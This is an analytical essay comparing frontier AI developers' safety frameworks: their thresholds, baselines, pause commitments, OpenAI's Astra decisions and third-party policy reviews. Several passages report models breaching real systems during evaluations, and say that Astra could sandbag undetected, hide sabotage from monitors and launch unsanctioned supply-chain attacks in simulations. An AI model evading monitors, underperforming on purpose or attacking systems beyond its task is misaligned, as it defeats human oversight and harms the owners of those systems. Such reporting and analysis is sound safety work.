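The difference between defining thresholds by ability and by expected harm may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines its critical levels as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need for one of them. Its staff check for those capabilities with early warning evaluations, and they set alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels so that a model does not reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. Google's testers and OpenAI's may therefore run similar tests. Any important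 disagreement would be in the estimates that connect Google's tests to harm, which Google's framework does not include.

### Help compared with what?

A claim that a model helps someone is incomplete without a baseline. The companies have chosen quite different ones.

| Threshold | The comparison |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" for biology | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Google, all misuse thresholds | A world without generative AI |
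| Anthropic, novel weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | None stated |
| Amazon, CBRN weapons | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Meta's 2025 policy, "Critical" | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" the attack |

OpenAI and Google compare a model with a fixed baseline from before AI could help much. Amazon's baseline moves as better tools become public. Meta's 2025 baseline also moved, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model would also enable.

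The choice of baseline, which Alaga and Chen examined in 2025, can determine whether a model crosses a company's threshold. Suppose a person with basic training has a 1 percent chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, a 4 percent chance with AI models that anyone can already use, and a 5 percent chance with a company's new model. Suppose the company also counts help as meaningful if it adds at least two percentage points. The new model crosses that threshold if the company compares it with the tools of 2021, because it adds four points, but not if the company compares it with models that are already public, because it adds only one point.

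The gap between the two baselines grows with each release. If ten more models come out, each adding one percentage point and then becoming part of the public baseline for the next, the person's chance rises from 5 percent to 15 percent. All ten models cross the threshold when measured against the fixed baseline, but none does when measured against the moving one.

There is a good argument for the moving baseline. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, a company that withholds its own model may give up a lot of benefit for very little safety. But every developer can make the same argument about every other developer's model, so the total danger can grow without anybody being responsible for it.

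Of these thresholds, Meta's "uniquely enable" depends most on what else attackers could use. If a company finished a model in March that was the only one able to get a novice through an attack, the model would meet the condition. If a rival released an equally able model in April, the first model would no longer meet it, even though it hadn't changed and attackers now had two models to choose from. Meta's lower level, "High", limited this problem by covering models that gave significant help towards an attack without enabling it. But whether help is significant also depends on what else the attacker could use.

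The fixed baselines have their own problems, mostly practical. An evaluator who wants to measure help relative to 2021 needs a comparison group that works without AI, which is getting harder to arrange now that ordinary search engines and office software include it. The two baselines also differ slightly. A world without generative AI still contains the scientific papers and laboratory services that have appeared since 2021. If a new laboratory service that uses no AI made the weapon much easier to produce, Google's baseline would include it, but OpenAI's 2021 baseline would not.

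Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons is looser than either, though probably not by much, since the best models of 2023 were weak by current standards. Anthropic's lack of a baseline for non-novel weapons matters more. "Significantly help" must mean help compared with something, and if Anthropic's evaluators compared a very capable new model with the public models of 2026, they could find that it gave no significant help. That reading is unlikely, because Anthropic promises that its risk reports will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other companies' models.

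A policy can also use one baseline for its threshold and another for the decision that follows. To decide whether a model has reached a critical level, Google compares it with a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release, it may consider what other public models can do. It gives the example that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, the marginal risk of releasing another "is likely low". The baseline can therefore still move at the release decision, where it can affect the outcome most, so Google's policy is less strict than its threshold alone suggests.

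Anthropic allows the same kind of argument but makes it harder to use. If the risk from AI across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, its report has to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to raise public awareness. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. But if the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both explicitly approve the report.

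### Dangers that only some policies cover

For several dangers, even the three leading companies do not all have a threshold, although these comparisons assume that each company does.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold and a tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under research | Same levels as above |
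| Cyberattacks | None | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| Manipulation of people | None | Handled outside the policy | One exploratory threshold |
| Models that act against their developers' wishes | One threshold | Under research | One tracked level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |

"Under research" refers to OpenAI's Research Categories, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for a formal threshold. They include "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, and "undermining safeguards", which covers deception and sabotage. OpenAI studies these abilities and in some cases requires extra evidence about them once a model is dangerous in another way.

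Companies disagree about manipulation partly because they are unsure how to study it. Google describes its manipulation research as "nascent" and warns that its threshold may change substantially. OpenAI deals with persuasion through other means, such as its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. A model that could change the beliefs of millions of people might therefore cross a threshold at Google but be handled through these other measures at OpenAI.

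The widest gap is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has already applied its upper threshold. A model meets this threshold if, given suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach this level.

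Google's cyber threshold is much less specific. It applies if a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A model like Astra would be an obvious candidate, but whether it meets the threshold also depends on how well defenders respond. Google mentions automated defence and social adaptation as reasons not to recommend costlier security for models at this level. If those defences worked very well, a model with Astra's abilities might add less harm than its test results suggest.

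Under Anthropic's version 3.4, such a model would get no cyber label. The closest threshold concerns AI systems with extensive access and enough independence to carry out sabotage, whether on purpose or by accident. That might cover a model that attacked systems on its own initiative, but applying it to a model that helped a criminal break into a hospital would be a stretch. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all included cyberattacks in their 2025 policies, so Anthropic is the exception among the six.

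Although Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the company says that its usage policy and other research deal with concerns outside that policy. Its separate compliance framework addresses SB 53, which counts some AI cyberattacks as catastrophic risks. Still, customers would be wrong to assume that every leading developer's main safety policy has a cyber threshold.

### Automated AI research

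The three leading companies' danger thresholds are most similar for AI that automates AI research. The companies have much the same worry, that AI could speed up its own development until new dangers appeared faster than people could deal with them. Under each policy, either a model that can replace researchers or unusually fast progress would signal the danger.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Faster progress |
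|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the baseline rate |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months |
| Google | Any of its teams working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, which a model meets if its effect, compared with 2024, equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google treats its two tests as separate levels and recommends stronger security for the one in the first column than for the one in the second. Meeting either test is enough to reach Anthropic's threshold or OpenAI's upper one.

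A model that could do everything a human researcher does, better and more cheaply, would cross the threshold under all three policies. The policies can differ on less capable models. Suppose AI has progressed three times as fast as in 2024 for six months, but models still can't completely replace any researcher. This would fall well short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which requires a fivefold increase. It would probably meet Google's, since a tripling is substantial by most standards. It would meet Anthropic's if 2024 was a fair baseline and the trend seemed likely to lead to even faster progress.

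Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed of the three. It requires the current pace of progress to be double each of two rates: the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the increase.

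Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81. A company could double its researchers' output and get a much smaller gain, because research also needs computing power and time to run experiments.

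The threshold is detailed, but Anthropic wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which readers could take to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in Version 3.1 that it meant progress. In Version 3.4, released in July, it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because the pace might stay that way.

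Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Because 1.97 is so close to the threshold, small choices in how to measure progress could determine whether Anthropic had crossed it.

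On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

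The same facts would probably not have met the thresholds in the other two policies. Anthropic's wording applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Google's applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development, and OpenAI's test of speed also requires the faster progress to have happened already. The same forecasts alone would therefore not have put Google or OpenAI over its threshold for faster progress. The measured acceleration was also far below the fivefold increase in OpenAI's policy, although a nearly twofold increase might well count as "substantial" under Google's.

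There is good reason to let expectations count, because a company that waits to measure faster progress in finished models may act too late. By then, the research behind those models is already over. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in its filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and that it had redacted some of its forecasts from earlier material. Anthropic used its forecasts to declare a threshold met, which is less worrying than if another company used them to dismiss a high measurement because it expected progress to slow down.

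### Why the companies keep thresholds flexible

Anthropic favors flexibility mainly because it tried being more precise and had trouble. Its 2023 policy required a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin of safety between the models it had tested and ones that might be dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had also run one set of tests three days late, which it attributed to improving them. The 2024 version dropped the fixed buffer and allowed six months between assessments instead of three.

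Anthropic also worried that a test chosen in advance might miss a new danger, or trigger when a model was still well short of the threshold. It therefore began to ask its staff for an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, supported by the best tests available at the time. In version 3.4, it adds that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards the model will then need.

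Google gives a similar reason when it writes that the science is still developing and that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". But it also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". That second reason is about values, so better tests would not remove it. Even if researchers could measure biological risk perfectly, Google would still have to decide how much innovation to give up to reduce it, and might still prefer not to commit to an answer in advance.

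OpenAI is less committed to flexible wording, at least in principle, because it sets formal thresholds only for dangers it can measure. Some dangers therefore have no threshold for now. In version 2, for example, OpenAI moved autonomous replication from a tracked category to a research category, partly because it thought its account of the threat was not yet mature enough. But OpenAI's thresholds also contain plenty of undefined words. Its upper cyber threshold requires a model to find flaws in "many" critical systems but sets no minimum number.

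The short record so far fits the companies' explanation reasonably well. Anthropic made its research threshold more exact twice in 2026, even though crossing it would be burdensome, and declared it met four months after the second change. OpenAI put Astra above a cyber threshold that it could have interpreted more leniently. Companies that wanted loose wording only to avoid their commitments could easily have used it in both cases. But neither case shows how a company would behave if a competitor was about to overtake it, and both companies decided for themselves when the evidence was sufficient.

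Anthropic concedes that its approach "creates a challenge", since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Outside reviewers could help with words like "significant" and "many" by interpreting them the same way for every company. They would have a harder time with the baselines. Even if a reviewer confirmed that OpenAI had correctly compared its model with the tools of 2021, and that Amazon had correctly compared its own with what is public today, the two companies could still reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models.

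## What a company must do when a threshold is crossed

A threshold matters because of what the company must do once a model crosses it. Most frontier safety policies broadly require adequate safeguards before the company goes further. This leaves open who judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and by what standard. It is also unclear whether the duty applies before further training, before the company's own staff use the model, or only before release, and what the company must do if its safeguards prove too weak while a competitor is a month behind.

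### One promise, five versions

The table compares how five companies have filled these gaps. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft use their February 2025 wording, which Google and Meta have since replaced.

| Company and date of wording | Who decides | Standard | Before which step | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The benefits justify the remaining risk | Development and deployment, with reports every three to six months | No general duty to pause, but a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
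| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Release at "High"; further development too at "Critical" | Add safeguards or change the release; at "Critical", halt development until a standard exists |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A corporate governance body | An adequate safety case | General release | The company may put release or development on hold |
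| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | Risk no higher than "moderate" | Release at "High"; further development at "Critical" | Withhold the model; at "Critical", stop developing it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates | Risk no higher than "medium", and benefits that outweigh it | Deployment | Pause development and deployment until safeguards catch up |

(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

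In every row, the company's own people decide. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest alternatives. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which is reasonable for a business but favours the smallest fix that might work.

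People can even dispute whether a company still has the team that makes these judgments. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Outside reviewers can comment on a company's decision but mostly cannot block it. Anthropic must get an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model past the company's automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to assess the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so a damning review could appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. OpenAI's *Our first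 phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced outside assessors from four organisations, including METR, to examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models.

The standards are no easier to compare than the thresholds were. OpenAI's group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and what other companies have already released, but the framework doesn't specify how much remaining risk is too much. In April 2025, a critic complained in the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI must write a report explaining how each safeguard addresses each route to harm, although two honest committees could reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

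When a company must act matters because models can cause harm before they are released. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. A rule that companies had to meet only by the time of release would have come too late in these cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now describes different protections for each stage: containing models during research, testing their alignment before internal use, and guarding against misuse once customers have access.

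A duty that applies before internal use can still be unclear. For models at the "High" cyber level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, before large-scale internal deployment. But it describes part of the danger as arising only when combined with long-range autonomy, an ability for which OpenAI has no formal threshold. A reader could take autonomy to be a condition of the duty or just an explanation for it. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitments and violated California's SB 53 by releasing a new coding model. OpenAI denied the allegation, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

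### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known promise to stop. It described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. If a model was about to require the next AI Safety Level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Version 2.2, from May 2025, was the last version built around this idea.

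Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how the exception grew in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the policy was conditional in principle, though many readers thought the pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

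The old policy did affect what Anthropic built. To meet its third safety level, ASL-3, the company developed classifiers that block content about chemical and biological weapons, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. Version 2.2 of the policy relaxed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that attackers were more likely to get round the model's refusals than to steal the model, which may well be right.

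The next levels looked much harder to meet. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic's tests were also less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results were poor evidence for that. It could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

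Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic justified this as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

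This argument holds only if rivals would carry on and the good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier outweighs both the danger from its own models and the chance that a public pause would have changed other people's minds. Nobody can estimate these things well. The argument also has the same weakness as a moving baseline, because every other developer could make it too, and then nobody would stop.

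If a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. But it recommends that developers in general make a strong argument that the model won't make attacks with such weapons significantly more likely. Making that argument would probably require security at about RAND's fourth level, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic could therefore comply with its own policy and release the model without doing what it thinks the whole industry needs to do to keep the risk reliably low.

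Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past its automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise would require a delay if Anthropic had four close competitors, three careful and one careless, which is the situation that worried it in the first place. In April 2026, it clarified that it might pause in other situations too, and the current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

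Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do this.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy. The pause commitment had meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. They doubt that people will react as strongly to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation.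 They say it could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading. In their view, Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. The exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They therefore prefer dropping the promise openly, together with the new risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

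Their case for honesty is strong if Anthropic was never going to pause, and they already thought a pause was unlikely. But a company can benefit from a promise to stop without ever stopping, because staff can cite the promise when they ask for more time or money. Anthropic credits the old policy with making safeguards a requirement for launching models. It wants its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, to create similar pressure, but says the goals are not hard commitments.

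The change also affects how to interpret Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to a pause or very expensive safeguards, so Anthropic had a reason to avoid admitting it. Under the new policy, the declaration brought some new duties but no automatic pause. It supports the view that companies are more candid when a rule is less burdensome, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety than the same declaration would have been under version 2.2.

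### What happens when a rival is less careful

Ten months earlier, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a comparable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

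These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's old footnote, but competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when the conditions aren't met. OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It could conclude that a weaker safeguard is enough because a similar model is already available, without formally lowering the requirement.

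Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic later made a similar argument, but Google made its version in a general statement about the framework and did not separate the measures it would take alone from those it would take only with others.

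Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each plan to protect their next model at level eight, and a fourth company releases an equally dangerous model at level three. OpenAI could drop to level four if it was satisfied that this added little to the overall risk, and it would have to say so publicly. If Anthropic's existing protections were at level six, it would have to maintain them but wouldn't have to raise them to level eight. Google's statement set no minimum, so a reader couldn't tell how far it might lower its safeguards. All three companies have publicly recognised the same problem, but they differ on what minimum, if any, they would keep in response.

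### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI's policy faced its first test at the "Critical" level in August 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. Its framework already contained instructions for such a model, and OpenAI followed some more closely than others.

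| What OpenAI wrote in April 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical" | It announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework, and then classified and released Astra under the existing version |
| It would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard | It paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued work that did |
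| It would sufficiently minimise the risk during development | It added stricter isolation and monitored all of Astra's use of tools |
| It would sufficiently minimise the risk before release | It judged on September 1 that it had done so, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |

The second row is the difficult one. The framework's instruction to "halt further development" lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard. On a literal reading, the company could resume work as soon as it wrote one down. OpenAI announced stricter security controls at the same time as its concerns about Astra, so it could argue that it had already specified what was needed for the work that continued. But most people who read the instruction in 2025 would probably have expected a complete stop until the safeguards against misuse were ready too. It is also unclear whether the instruction applied as soon as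 OpenAI couldn't rule the level out, or only once OpenAI decided that Astra had reached it.

OpenAI did slow down, though Astra's threshold was only part of the reason. For two weeks, it paused some of its training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI later described this pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra was not involved. It also held back a larger training run until August 28 while it set higher security standards for the training environment. OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra when it explained the general slowdown. The effect of the Astra finding is clearest in the new controls. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, it began to monitor every internal use of Astra with tools, not just training and tests.

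OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it was watching. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm; otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity. For the public release, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

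OpenAI did not say how good Astra's safeguards had to be. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts, so the figure doesn't show that the safeguards were inadequate. But without a pass mark, readers can't use the refusal rate to judge whether they were good enough.

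The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was also mixed. In an OpenAI test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to attack them 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. On launch day, however, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. On September 28, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the tests were different, but the institute reported its finding almost four weeks after OpenAI had judged the safeguards sufficient.

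The outside testing company Irregular found that Astra was much better at hacking than Sol but still had clear limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones, and none of the "Elite" ones. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited the Elite result.

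Stronger evidence for the label came on December 1. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security experts had reviewed its design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, broke into it in all twelve attempts. The original GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. In its blog post on the test, the institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

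The test provides much less evidence about whether OpenAI was right to release Astra. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results are evidence of what an attacker might do after getting past the safeguards, but not of how hard it is to get past them. They do make OpenAI's judgment in September more consequential, because the danger of a failed safeguard depends on what the model can do without it.

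### Restraint without a threshold

Anthropic had made a more cautious decision in April 2026, although its policy had no cyber threshold. It restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, instead of releasing it generally. Two months earlier, version 3.0 of the policy had removed the references to cyber operations. Version 2.2 had no formal cyber threshold either, but it listed cyber operations as an ability under active assessment. Anthropic gave no reason for the removal. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to believe that cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

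OpenAI's policy would probably have permitted a wider release of a similar model. The AI Security Institute tested several models on 95 exercises that require exploiting a security flaw to find hidden text. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on the expert exercises, slightly ahead of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI did not classify GPT-5.5 as Critical, so its framework allowed general release once the company judged the safeguards sufficient. Someone who read only the two policies would therefore have expected OpenAI to be more careful than Anthropic with a model like Mythos.

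Decoupling usually means that a company does less than its policy says, but with Mythos, Anthropic did more. It may have acted because of its usage policy, its legal duties, advice from security experts or fear of what would happen, none of which depends on a threshold in its main safety policy. Which company is more cautious can also change quickly. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back parts of Astra's development, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

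OpenAI had still published a definition of "Critical" and a list of consequences, so outsiders could compare its actions with its promises and find that it had not clearly halted development. They could not do this for Mythos. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking any cyber commitment in its main safety policy, and it could do the same with its next model.

Both companies also seem to have wanted to take these precautions. The harder case is a policy that requires more than the company would otherwise do, and OpenAI's halt clause is the closest example here. OpenAI did less than the plainest reading of the clause required, and it is now rewriting the framework. It could define the Critical standard that the 2025 version left blank, or reword the clause to match what it did in August.

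## Measuring convergence from the text alone

Analysts who want to know whether frontier safety policies agree usually start with the documents, because companies publish those and keep most of their internal records private. They can check which elements each policy contains, grade how well it covers them, or use software to score how similar the texts are. These methods can give very different impressions of the same policies, and none of them shows whether two companies would make the same decision about the same model.

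### Counting what is there

For the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements* report, METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
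| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

METR awarded 89 of 108 possible ticks (12 companies × 9 elements), or 82 percent. Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. This is good evidence of nominal convergence, since most of the policies have much the same parts. A count is also a quick way to find real gaps. Cohere's policy had no capability thresholds or halting conditions, so it differed from Anthropic's on any reading of the wording.

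A tick is much weaker evidence of what a policy requires. Microsoft earned its tick for capability thresholds by defining four levels of help towards a weapon, based on the user's skill and whether the weapon is new. Magic, which makes coding models, earned the same tick with "high-level, illustrative capability levels" and a promise to develop detailed tests later. G42's initial list of thresholds covers cases where a model "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which could describe almost any model that writes code.

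The tick for accountability is even easier to earn, because METR counted intentions to set up oversight. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got it. OpenAI has a board committee that reviews safety decisions, and the board can reverse them, while Google DeepMind referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

Counts can also mislead about trends. METR's first edition, published in August 2024, covered three policies, all with capability thresholds. By December 2025 the share had fallen to nine in twelve, or 75 percent. The original three still had thresholds, but newcomers such as Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had written policies without them. Someone comparing only the two figures could mistake this for companies moving apart. To measure a trend, an analyst has to follow the same companies from one edition to the next.

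A correct tick can go out of date quickly. METR's tick for Anthropic under halting development refers to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and within three months Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, keeping only promises to delay in two situations. If someone updating the table counts those two promises, the total stays at eight and a major change doesn't appear in the table. If they don't, Anthropic gets the same blank as Cohere, which never promised anything of the kind. They could split the element into smaller ones, but with enough splitting they would be grading the policies instead of counting the elements in them.

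### Grading the wording

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, grades the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0 percent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 25 percent for partial coverage with little detail, 50 percent for decent coverage with important gaps, and 100 percent for exemplary coverage. Intermediate scores of 10, 75 and 90 percent were also possible. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so readers can see the basis for it.

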